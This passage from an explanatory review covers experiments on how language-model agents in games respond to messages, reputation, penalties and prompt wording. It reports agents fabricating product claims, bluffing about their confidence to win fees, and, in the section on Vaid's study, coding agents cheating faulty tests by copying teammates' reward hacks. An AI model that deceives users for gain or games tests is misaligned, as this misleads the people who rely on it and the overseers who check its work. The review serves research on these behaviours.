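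This comparison doesn't show that the content of the messages mattered. The version with messages also gave the agents several paragraphs of advice, including a warning to read messages critically. In addition, each agent wrote a sentence between one action letter and the next, which might have been enough to break a habit of avoiding the previous letter.

### A placebo for a message

To test the effect of message content, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from games with messages, changing only the text just before the choice. They read the probability of each letter directly from the model instead of sampling repeatedly.

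If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing A in two consecutive rounds, the chance that the two choices differ is

E = p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

which can be rearranged as

E = (p₂ − p₁)² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]

The squared term is drift, the change in the agent's preference between rounds. The part in square brackets is uncertainty, the randomness within each round. If the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent still favors A but less strongly, and the chance of a switch is 0.42, of which 0.09 is drift and 0.33 is uncertainty. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the agent's preference has reversed, and drift accounts for 0.81 of the 0.905 chance of a switch.

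The researchers compared seven conditions. The placebo text listed irrelevant facts, such as that the sky is blue. The table shows the reduction in expected switching for each text, in percentage points, compared with no message. A negative number means the text increased switching.

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
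| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Placebo, shown as unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Placebo, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Qwen, unrelated text had more than half the effect of a real message, so an experiment that only compared messages with silence would have overstated the effect of their content. This placebo effect was mostly a reduction in uncertainty (6.4 points), with little change in drift (1.0). The partner's message reduced uncertainty by 8.7 points and drift by 4.2, so it also kept Qwen's preference steadier from round to round.

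The apparent sender also mattered. When the program presented a message as the partner's, it worked equally well whether Qwen or the partner had written it. Both agents' messages worked much less well when presented as Qwen's own. This doesn't show that Qwen ignored the content, because the two agents may often have written similar messages.

A placebo message can itself change an agent's behavior. When both texts appeared as the partner's message, Qwen's switching was 21.1 points lower with the real one than with the placebo. But 8.2 of those points came from the placebo making Qwen switch more than it did with no message. A partner who says that the sky is blue before a strategic choice is behaving strangely, and an agent might reasonably find that partner harder to predict. A better placebo would be a message that fits the situation but reveals nothing about it, such as "I'm ready for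 this round".

Replay can miss much of the effect of messages, as Granite's results show. Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points in complete games with messages, but removing only the latest message in replay had almost no effect. The record still contained earlier messages and the steadier play that followed them, which may have been enough to keep Granite steady. Testing this would require complete games in which agents exchange placebo messages from the start. The researchers did not run such games.

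### The same message after a different move

Lorè and colleagues also replayed the decisions with an edited last round. The agent had always chosen A, and its partner had chosen either A or B. The partner then sent one of two standard messages, saying it would pursue either the mutually beneficial outcome or its own highest score. The table shows by how many percentage points the selfish message raised expected switching compared with the cooperative one.

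| Model | After the partner chose A | After the partner chose B | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.2 | −3.6 | 3.4 |
| Falcon | 39.8 | −0.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma | 11.9 | −24.3 | 18.1 |
| Granite | 19.9 | −12.7 | 16.3 |

The last column would be zero if the partner's previous move made no difference to the effect of the message. Averaging over the two moves would have hidden most of this pattern. Granite's average effect, for example, is only 3.6 points.

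The experiment doesn't show whether agents interpret the messages sensibly. Expected switching is equally low for an agent that always chooses A and one that always chooses B, so it doesn't show whether a selfish message made an agent more selfish. The probability of choosing A would have been more informative here.

Some of the edited histories were also inconsistent. The program added a statement that the agent had just chosen A, but left the earlier conversation unchanged. In games with messages, agents chose A in about 86% of rounds, so the edited summary may have contradicted the agent's last reply about one time in seven. Even in the first round, the program inserted the result of an earlier round that nobody had played.

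### Removing a component inside the network

Another experiment by Lorè and colleagues changed the network's activations and left the text alone. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. At every second layer, the researchers averaged these numbers after the cooperative message and after the selfish one, with the partner's two possible moves equally represented. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction d. In new games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they removed the part of the numbers h that lay along d each time the agent chose an action:

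h′ = h − (h · d)d

The agents still wrote their messages normally. In Qwen, removing this component at layer 22 of 28 raised switching from 6% to 70%. In Falcon, removing it at layer 20 raised switching by 58 points. Removing it at layer 18 or earlier did not significantly increase switching in either model.

Play was regenerated, so each altered action fed into the next round. The result is good evidence that steady play depends on something in the later layers, but not that this component represents what the messages mean. The two messages also favour different actions, so d may mostly represent the choice between A and B. The researchers did not remove a random direction for comparison in these games, so other damage to the same layers might have had a similar effect.

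The whole study has further limits. It tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to much larger ones. It always presented the history in the same format and the options as A and B in the same order. It also measured only the models' actions.

### Making the message the outcome

To study messages with replay, the experimenter has to stop the recorded game one step earlier, before the agent writes its message. The agent then writes many messages in response to each version of the history, and a program scores them. For the laptop seller, the score could be the claimed battery life in hours.

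The prompt must also allow messages to change in the way the experiment is meant to detect. Lorè and colleagues told their agents not to disclose their actions or strategy in messages, so those messages would probably contain few promises, whatever the history. An experimenter who wants to study promises should remove that instruction from every condition.

Claude's sudden honesty in the Diner's Dilemma would be a good case to test. The experimenter could stop each game after the first round and sample second-round announcements with four versions of the agent's notes:

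- the original notes, which describe broken promises
- notes of the same length saying that everyone kept their word
- the original notes, but about players who have since left the table
- no notes

If the broken promises caused the change, agents should announce the expensive dish mainly after reading the original notes. If they do so equally often after any kind of notes, the cause is more likely the notes' presence or format. Notes about players who have left use the same vocabulary as the original notes, so they test whether words like "defected" are enough to cause the change.

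The agent must also write a new private plan for each version, because the notes appear in the planning prompt and the announcement prompt repeats the plan. Otherwise, the original notes would still influence the announcement in every condition through the old plan. The experimenter could replace the agent's notes with a plain list of announcements and actions, which would remove the agent's own wording as a possible cause.

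The game could then continue from each version with scripted partners that always keep their word. This would show how long the effect of one bad round lasts.

### Messages with no agreed meaning

In Buscemi and colleagues' numerical-signalling games, the random numbers that the program substituted for agents' messages serve as a kind of placebo. In one-shot games, receivers' actions depended detectably on the numbers only when another agent had written them.

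The presence of random numbers still seemed to affect cooperation, even though it didn't seem to matter which numbers appeared. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of Mistral Large agents with cooperative personalities cooperated 59% of the time when the program inserted random numbers, compared with 95% in the other six conditions, one of which had no messages. Mutual information between numbers and actions cannot detect an effect that is the same for every list of numbers, so a study also needs a condition without messages.

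Buscemi and colleagues regard one-shot games as the cleaner test because no earlier round could influence both the message and the action. In repeated games, receivers' actions depended on the numbers they received in 29 of 69 combinations when agents wrote the numbers as messages, but in only 3 of 61 when the numbers were random. The shared history could explain some of this difference.

Even the one-shot test has a weakness, because the second agent saw the first agent's list before writing its own. In one game, the first agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, and the second agent continued it. If the first agent's list also reflects what it is about to do, its action will be correlated with the reply even if it ignores the reply. Random lists don't depend on the first agent's list, so they don't control for this. A replay would, because the experimenter could keep the first agent's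 list, swap the reply for one from another game and see whether the action changes.

One of their repeated games also shows that actions can change while messages stay the same. The game was ten rounds of Snowdrift, in which each player would prefer the other to clear the road. The reward was five for defecting against a cooperator and three for mutual cooperation. A selfish agent sent a list of ten fives every time. Its cooperative partner sent mostly threes, and began by cooperating but ended by defecting. The partner's first and last messages were the same, so anyone who measured only the messages would have missed the change.

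### Memory across games

History can also carry over from one game to the next. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had agents based on GPT-5.1 play Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority of "evil" players tries to sabotage missions. Before each mission, the players discuss whom to send and vote on a team. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote observations about one another, which they could read in later games. In the main experiment, the same five agents played 50 games in a row.

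A keyword search found 105 references to past games in the agents' discussions. For instance, one agent favoured a pair that "historically plays a bit more conservatively". This suggests that memories influenced what agents said, but the keywords included "usually" and "previous", which an agent without memory could also use to describe an earlier mission in the same game.

Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, matched by number of players. Running the same search on both sets would have provided a baseline, but the paper compares the sets only by which side won. Across all group sizes, the evil side won 67% of games with memory and 80% without. That gap is less than twice its standard error even if we treat all the games as independent, although those linked by memory are not.

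Reputation seemed to affect who was chosen for missions. Ellawela counted the positive descriptions of each player over the first 20 games. Over the next 30, the two players with the most praise had 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 for the two with the least.

However, this comparison covers only four players, whose names never changed. The models may have preferred certain names, or the more popular players may have drawn good roles more often. The agents also wrote their descriptions after learning everyone's role, so a player's reputation partly reflected the roles it had drawn.

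Swapping the notes would test the effect of reputation more directly. Alice was among the most praised players, and Bob was among the least praised. After game 20, the experimenter could exchange the observations about Alice and Bob, keep the roles and speaking order fixed, and run the next game many times with both the original and the swapped notes. If reputation matters, Bob should get more of the invitations when the notes are swapped.

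## Future consequences: reputation, penalties and placebo reminders

If the laptop seller will never see the buyer again, a false claim about the battery can only help the seller, but it may lose the seller many later sales if the buyer orders every week. An agent that adapts to incentives should therefore be more honest when it has more future business to lose, even if nobody has caught it yet. An experimenter can test this by keeping past interactions the same and changing how much the future matters.

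### When honesty pays

Suppose that claiming ten hours instead of six earns the seller an extra $30 this week. If the buyer finds out, the seller loses $20 of profit in every later week. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar earned next week. The future loss is then 20δ + 20δ² + …, which adds up to 20δ/(1 − δ). In general, honesty pays if

g ≤ qLδ/(1 − δ)

where g is the one-off gain from lying, L the loss in each later round and q the chance that the buyer discovers the lie. If the buyer always checks, honesty pays when δ is at least 0.6. If the buyer checks half the time, δ must be at least 0.75.

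The same formula applies when the relationship can end at random. If the buyer has a 10% chance of moving away each week, the seller should multiply δ by 0.9.

The prediction changes if the last week is known in advance. The seller has nothing to lose in that week, so it will exaggerate, and a buyer who expects this will ignore the claim. Being honest the week before therefore brings the seller no later benefit, so it exaggerates then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. In practice, people often build reputations even in games with a known end. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's payoffs is enough to make this rational.

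*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applies a similar idea to communication. The receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy, and the sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy has a reason to do this too, so that it will be believed later when it tells a lie that matters. We therefore can't tell from weeks of honest messages whether a seller is honest or is waiting for a better time to lie. We would learn more by announcing that the next order is the last, or by making one order much larger than the others.

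A public reputation score extends these incentives to partners who never meet again, since a lie to one buyer can put off all the others. But the score may make buyers more careful rather than sellers more honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a study of agents in a sustainability game, reports that reputation mechanisms made deceptive signals less effective, although this does not show that agents sent fewer of them.

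### One game with several futures

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the game's horizon and how information about reputations spread. Nine agents played a game in which a donor could give up 1 point so that a recipient gained 5. Partners never met twice, so a recipient couldn't repay the donor directly. In some runs, the recipient posted a public message about what the donor had done, and every later partner could read it.

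Donors and recipients swapped roles for their next game, each with a new partner. If a bad report would make all future donors refuse, giving is in a donor's interest when 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.2. Without public messages, or with a known last round, purely self-interested players should never give. The table shows how often donors gave in five of the versions, for five of the eight models.

| Model | No messages, no fixed end, δ = 0.99 | Messages, known end, δ = 0.99 | Messages, no fixed end, δ = 0.1 | Messages, no fixed end, δ = 0.5 | Messages, no fixed end, δ = 0.99 |
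|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek and o4-mini follow the theory closely. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time when there were messages, whatever the future was worth, so a study that tested only the last column would have mistaken its habit for a response to reputation. (The published results for a known end without messages are identical to those for a different game in the same study, so they are probably a copying error.)

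The versions without a fixed end also stopped after 36 rounds, although the prompt told the agents that play would continue indefinitely. Telling them this still changes their incentives, because it alters the payoffs they have reason to expect. But the prompts also advised the agents to use backward induction (reasoning from the last round, as described above) when the end was known, and a different method when it was not. Zhu and colleagues removed this advice only in games without a fixed end, where DeepSeek and o4-mini then gave every time. The advice may therefore have caused some of the refusals in games with a known end.

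The comparison between discount factors is cleaner because it changes only one number in the prompt. DeepSeek and o4-mini changed their behaviour on the correct side of 0.2. However, each cell includes only five games, in which each agent made four decisions as a donor.

The outcome here is an action, but in a further version donors also reported publicly on their own behaviour. DeepSeek gave every time and always told the truth, while Qwen never gave and told the truth in only 36% of its reports. Because DeepSeek never refused, its perfect honesty score doesn't show that it would admit to refusing. Donors made these reports only at δ = 0.99, so testing whether honesty depends on the future would require varying δ and comparing the reports of donors that had refused.

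### Bluffing about confidence

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) varied the weight given to the future and directly measured the message a language model sent. The model reported high or low confidence that it could do a task to a simulated user, who then either delegated the task or did it herself. The model earned a fee whenever she delegated, even if it failed. She learned whether it could do the task only if she delegated.

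The prompt told the model its true chance of success, so an inflated report couldn't be an honest mistake. The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard tasks, which it would probably fail.

Full honesty can't be an equilibrium in this game, even though reputation matters. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The agent would then lose nothing by bluffing (L in the formula above would be zero), so it would bluff.

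In some situations, one failure after a bluff would cost the agent the user's trust, and with it the next fee. Let w be the weight on the current fee, 1 − w the weight on the next one, and s the chance of succeeding at a hard task. Always bluffing then pays if

w > (1 − w)(1 − s)

With s at about 15%, the threshold is w = 0.46. The theory predicts a moderate rate of bluffing below the threshold and constant bluffing above it. The model's bluffing rate was roughly flat below the threshold and rose by 12 percentage points once w crossed it.

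The rise was 16 points in situations where the user's trust would survive a failure. The theory predicts constant bluffing there at every weight, so the model was responding to a risk that did not exist. In answers to other questions, it put the chance of delegation after a high report at 68%, when delegation was certain, and valued the next fee at less than half its guaranteed amount. These errors may explain the rise, since its reports nearly always maximised the payoffs it had stated.

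So the model may have reasoned consistently from false beliefs about its user. An experimenter who compared only its messages with the theory might have concluded that it handled incentives badly. The stated beliefs could be rationalisations, though. Asking for them may also have made the model calculate more than it otherwise would, and a run without those questions would help to test that.

The researchers also tried real mathematics questions, without telling the model its chance of success. When asked directly, it overstated its accuracy by 10 points on average. In the game, it did so by 19 points, and its confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were right. This version is closer to real use, but the two prompts differ greatly, so it is weaker evidence that the fee caused the inflation.

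In both studies, the agent learned about future consequences mostly by reading about them. An agent might ignore a penalty it has only read about but respond to one it has received, or the reverse.

### A marketplace that sees only complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested merchant agents that faced consequences for their claims. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and revised its own listing over six rounds. Buyers preferred listings with more desirable attributes, so adding "waterproof" to an ordinary bag's listing could win a sale. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of added attributes that the product's full record didn't support.

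The four models were first asked to be honest, but they still fabricated between 43% and 93% of the time across six wordings and two kinds of competitive pressure. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty reduced fabrication much, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B mostly kept fabricating.

A real platform can't check every claim, so the penalty in this study depends on complaints. The complaint rate in a round is

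D = pH + f(1 − H) + ε

where H is the harm done by false claims, p the chance that a misled buyer complains, f the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake, and ε random noise. H grows with the merchant's fabrication and with its reputation, because a trusted merchant reaches more buyers. Suppose that p is 60% and f is 5%. An honest merchant then gets complaints from about 5% of buyers, and one with H = 0.5 from about 32.5%.

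The platform lowers the merchant's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1, by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall strength of the penalty and τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. With τ at about 7.5%, the platform doesn't penalize the honest merchant in this example, and it penalizes the other for the 25 points above τ. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the tolerance.

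The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations. Buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ set at about 3.6, the penalty for a given complaint rate above the tolerance is about 4.6 times as large for a top-rated merchant as for one with no reputation. A merchant with a low rating sells less, but reputation recovers a little each round.

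### Lying for free, lying at a cost, and a placebo

Yang and colleagues tested whether the penalty changes what merchants write by comparing it with a free-lying arm, in which the program kept reputation high whatever the merchant claimed. The merchant's instructions said that sales depended on reputation but not that false claims would damage it.

They also added a reflection note, which the program showed to a merchant only after its reputation had fallen. The note said that the merchant's score and sales had dropped because of whatever it had changed in its last listing, and ended, "Reverse that specific change this round." It didn't mention honesty or name the offending claim. A merchant in the free-lying arm never saw the note, because its reputation never fell.

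A simple comparison of these two arms would confuse the penalty with the note, so the study used four.

| Arm | Penalty for complaints | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Placebo |
| C | Yes | Placebo |
| D | Yes | Reflection note |

The placebo was a request for the merchant to review the organisation and wording of its listings. It was about as long as the reflection note and did not mention reputation, sales or honesty. The program inserted it in the same rounds that the corresponding merchant in arm D saw the real note. Matching the timing matters because an interruption in round three could change a listing regardless of the note's content.

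The placebo had almost no effect. The difference in fabrication between arms A and B ranged from a 4-point increase to a 2-point reduction across models. The penalty by itself (B versus C) had very little effect either. Fabrication fell sharply only in arm D.

In the main version, the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run after the first fall in reputation. Fabrication was 57 points lower than in arm B for Gemma and 62 points lower for Llama, the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. The 95% intervals, calculated across 30 simulated markets, were about 3 or 4 points either side, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences. By the end, about 20% of Llama's added attributes and 16% of Gemma's were false.

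When the note appeared only in the round after their reputation fell, merchants became honest, recovered their reputation and then fabricated again. They may have forgotten the lesson when the reminder disappeared. Sobel's theory would also predict this pattern for a merchant that rebuilds its credibility in order to exploit it.

### Did the agent adapt, or the agent plus its scaffold?

Yang and colleagues interpret these results as self-interested honesty, in which merchants lie when lying has no consequences for them and hold back when it loses them sales. This holds for arm D compared with arm B, but the comparison between C and D matters more because those arms had the same penalty rule and differed only in their text. Merchants in arm C kept fabricating even though they could see their star rating and sales each round.

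In arm D, the scaffold (the program around the model) detected the fall in reputation, attributed it to the merchant's last change and instructed the merchant to undo that change. The model still had to identify the change, and it did so without any mention of false claims. But there is no evidence that it would have connected the lost sales with its claims without the scaffold's help.

The researchers also mention that when a version of the note appeared every round, merchants became honest in both arms, even the one where lying carried no penalty. The text alone could apparently produce honesty. They call this compliance and treat it as a reason to show the note only after a fall. With that change, the no-penalty arm fairly represents how merchants behave when the note doesn't influence them, but any response to the note is still a response to text.

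The experiment also lacks a useful fifth arm, in which merchants would face no penalty but would receive an instruction to reverse their last change at the same times as in arm D. The instruction could omit the lost sales, since mentioning them would be untrue in that arm. If fabrication fell as far as in arm D, the instruction to reverse would explain the effect. The placebo can't rule this out because it contained no instruction to undo anything. The version for merchants with memory even included an instruction to keep applying "whatever approach has been working", which is not neutral advice for merchants that had been lying successfully.

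A second test would lower a merchant's reputation just after it added a true attribute. A merchant that had learned which claims cause complaints might keep the attribute and look for another explanation for the drop, while one that followed the note would delete the attribute.

Whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether we are testing the agent alone or together with its scaffold. The two together do respond to past penalties, and a company that will deploy this combination may not care which part is responsible. If the company will use the same model without the note, the relevant result is arm C, which shows almost no adaptation. The study tried few wordings of the note, so we don't know how much the combination's response depends on the wording.

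### Stating the rule instead

In another condition, the prompt included an explanation every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, lower reputation and fewer buyers. Under the penalty, the merchants then attributed a drop in sales to their own claims in 27% to 69% of cases in their written reasoning, depending on the model. But the fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% with the reflection note.

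Yang and colleagues conclude that naming an incentive changes what a merchant says, but that only experiencing a cost changes what it does. This is slightly overstated, because the merchants in arm C experienced the cost and hardly changed. The two conditions also differ in more than experience, since the stated rule only explained the mechanism, whereas the note contained an order. For the open models, 50% is lower than the roughly 75% or more implied for the arms where lying cost nothing, so stating the rule may have helped somewhat.

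The models were also poor at fine adjustments. When the researchers told merchants that the platform allowed a small rate of complaints and asked them to stay just below it, the merchants overshot, fabricating 47% to 77% of their additions. A test that checks only for the best possible response would fail to detect agents that react to a penalty but can't judge its size.

### Watching somebody else get punished

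Agents can also learn about consequences from what happened to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with coding agents in November 2026. Vaid measured the code they submitted rather than their messages, but the design separates the effect of an example from the effect of its consequences unusually well.

Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Before submitting, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. The table shows how often agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in conditions from four of the 17 experiments.

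| What the agent saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no mention of how acceptance works | 6% |
| No cheats in the record, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no labels and no such statement | 64% |
| A cheat first accepted, then reversed after an audit that penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |

Seeing an unlabelled cheat raised cheating by 58 points. Telling agents that an audit had punished the cheat lowered cheating by 28 points, but most still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat cheated anyway. The example therefore seems to have mattered more than its rejection. The second row complicates this because 44% of agents who knew how acceptance worked cheated without seeing an example, which leaves less of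 the cheating for the example to explain.

Vaid offers two explanations for the spread of cheating. The first is that agents treat the accepted label as permission, but this can't explain why they also copied rejected cheats. The second is that agents learn from the record how to pass the test, since a teammate's cheat passes and honest attempts never do. They can use that method whether the cheat was labeled accepted or rejected. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

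This is a problem for any reputation test that shows an agent a punished lie. If the laptop seller reads that a rival claimed ten hours and lost its customers, it gets both a warning and a sales pitch to copy. Comparing this story with an empty history would mix the two effects, and the penalty might appear to do nothing or even to encourage lying. The seller should instead read about the same rival making the same claim in two versions, with the customers leaving in one and staying in the other. A third version, in which the rival honestly says six hours, would show how much of the seller's exaggeration comes from the example.

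## Ruling out the wording of the prompt

Suppose the laptop seller exaggerates less after the buyer complains, but the complaint has no effect once an experimenter moves the price list to the end of the prompt and replaces "buyer" with "customer". The first result would then hold only for the original version of the prompt.

A test for adaptation therefore needs to check both that what the agent says changes when the strategic situation changes and that it stays roughly the same when only the description changes. Either check is easy to pass alone. A seller that always writes "ten hours" will do so however the prompt is worded, and a seller that reacts to every detail of its prompt will also react to a complaint.

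Rewording may still change the overall rate of exaggeration, as in the earlier example of a history shown as a table or as prose. But being caught should clearly lower the rate under every reasonable wording.

Models can fail the first half even in very simple games. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors against two programs. The first program repeated its choice after a win, and after a loss it switched to whatever beats that choice. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of it on average, compared with 2.0 for people in an earlier experiment. The second program repeated its choice after a loss, and after a win it switched to whatever that choice beats. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of it, while the models finished 6.4 behind. Both programs are largely predictable, so a player that learns from the history should beat either one. The models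 date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Changes that should not matter

For the second half, the experimenter needs to change the prompt without changing the situation it describes. This is hard because most such changes can sometimes give the agent a good reason to respond differently.

| Change | Why it should be harmless | When it may matter legitimately |
|---|---|---|
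| Paraphrase | The facts and rules are the same | The new wording adds or drops a hint about the goal |
| Names and order of options | Labels carry no payoff | Players who need to match each other can use a label or position to coordinate |
| Cover story | The payoffs are the same | The story implies social norms, or suggests how the partner will behave |
| Language | A translation describes the same game | Speakers of that language may expect different behaviour |
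| Multiplying all payoffs by a constant | The better option stays better | The payoffs are real money and the agent dislikes risk |

A cover story is the most awkward case because it can contain information relevant to the player's choice. If a partner is more likely to cooperate among friends, a player who wants to match the partner should take that into account. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player who cares only about points has no use for the information.

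The last row needs a similar qualification. Multiplying every payoff by a positive constant multiplies every strategy's average payoff by the same constant, so an agent that maximises average points should behave as before. But multiplying amounts of money can change people's choices. Many would pass up a certain $4 for a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing, but take a certain $4 million over the same toss for $10 million. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the units and keeping the amount the same, for instance by paying the seller 3,000 cents instead of $30.

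### The same payoffs in different units

In December 2025, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* multiplied the payoffs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large tended to defect less. Many of the same researchers ran a much larger version of the experiment for *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, first posted in January 2026 and later revised with newer data.

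In the larger study, two copies of a model played ten rounds of a game framed as a criminal interrogation, each trying to keep its total penalty low. The penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10 at the ordinary scale. The study multiplied them by ten different scales, from 0.01 to 1,000, so at the smallest scale they were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1. The prompt also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". With five models, five languages and every pairing of personas, this came to 10,000 games.

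The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher cooperation was under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
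| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the lowest and highest of the ten averages. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. Even Claude's 8-point gap was larger than almost all the shuffled ones.

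The models also moved in different directions. The average gap within a model was 25 points, but averaging the five models together first reduces it to 15. A study that reported only the combined figure would have understated the problem.

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when given a selfish persona than a cooperative one. Qwen did so at every scale, cooperating 80% of the time as a selfish agent and 7% as a cooperative one. The researchers suggest that the story is ambiguous, since a suspect can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the police. If they are right, Qwen understood the instruction but applied it to cooperation with the police. The ambiguity doesn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger scales.

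We don't know what caused the effect of scale. In a small check with Gemini, writing the same penalties with an extra decimal place changed cooperation by about one point, while actually changing their size changed it by about ten. Number formatting is therefore an unlikely explanation for Gemini, but nobody ran the check on Grok, where the effect was largest. The penalties might also sound like prison sentences in an interrogation, so bigger numbers would suggest a more serious crime.

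The agents couldn't send messages, so the study didn't test whether rescaling changes what agents say. Three of the five models are their makers' small ones, and the study used a version of Grok that doesn't reason before answering, so rescaling might affect more capable models less. That would be easy to test, since the whole study cost less than $160, including pilot and failed runs.

### What ten moves reveal about a strategy

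Both rescaling studies also tried to identify each agent's strategy by comparing its ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move), and win-stay-lose-shift (repeat your last move if the partner cooperated, otherwise switch).

The larger study first checked which of the four rules exactly matched an agent's choices. Often several did. For example, an agent that cooperates for ten rounds with a cooperative partner matches three of the four. When this check didn't identify a single rule, a small neural network chose the closest. The researchers had trained the network on artificial players that followed the four rules with occasional mistakes, and it identified the correct rule for 98.5% of similar players.

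That accuracy applies only if the agent is following one of the rules. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay-lose-shift labels came from games that fitted no rule. The researchers therefore take a label to mean only that the agent's play resembles a rule. The December study kept only labels that its network gave a probability above 0.9, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier with four options can give one of them a high probability even when all four are wrong.

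A more direct approach is to measure how much an agent's next move depends on the last round. Let p(CD) be the chance of cooperating after the agent cooperated and its partner defected, and define p(CC), p(DC) and p(DD) in the same way. Then

reciprocity = ½ [p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)]

persistence = ½ [p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)]

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own. Persistence was larger in all five models. The two effects were fairly close in Claude, at 0.29 for persistence and 0.24 for reciprocity, while Qwen scored 0.75 and −0.10.

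Much of Qwen's persistence could come from the personas rather than from Qwen copying its own past moves. The calculation pools agents that cooperated 80% of the time with agents that cooperated 7%. An agent that has just cooperated probably belongs to the first group, so it will probably cooperate again, even if its past moves have no influence on it. With those two rates, the personas alone would produce a persistence of about 0.54. Calculating both measures separately for each persona would remove this effect.

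### One game, two stories

In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark for how cover stories affect a model's actions. They count two descriptions as equivalent if renaming the actions in one gives the other, with every payoff unchanged. Their robustness score is 1 if a model acts the same way under both descriptions and 0 if the description fully determines its action. For two equally common descriptions, the score is one minus the mutual information, in bits, between description and action.

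They read cooperation rates off the charts in a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari and did not run any models themselves. The study presented four games either as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends. Cooperating is best in a Stag Hunt if the other player also cooperates, and it is always best in Prisoner's Delight.

| Model and story | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Delight |
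|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, business | 9% | 13% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5, friends | 32% | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| GPT-4, business | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-4, friends | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2, business | 3% | 14% | 57% | 86% |
| Llama 2, friends | 91% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

As a precaution, the researchers reduced all the effects by 30%, a figure not based on any estimate of error. Without this reduction, the average robustness score is about 0.95 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 scores well largely because it rarely cooperated in any game, including the one where cooperating always gives the higher payoff. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also point out that a model can be robust because its choices don't depend on the game.

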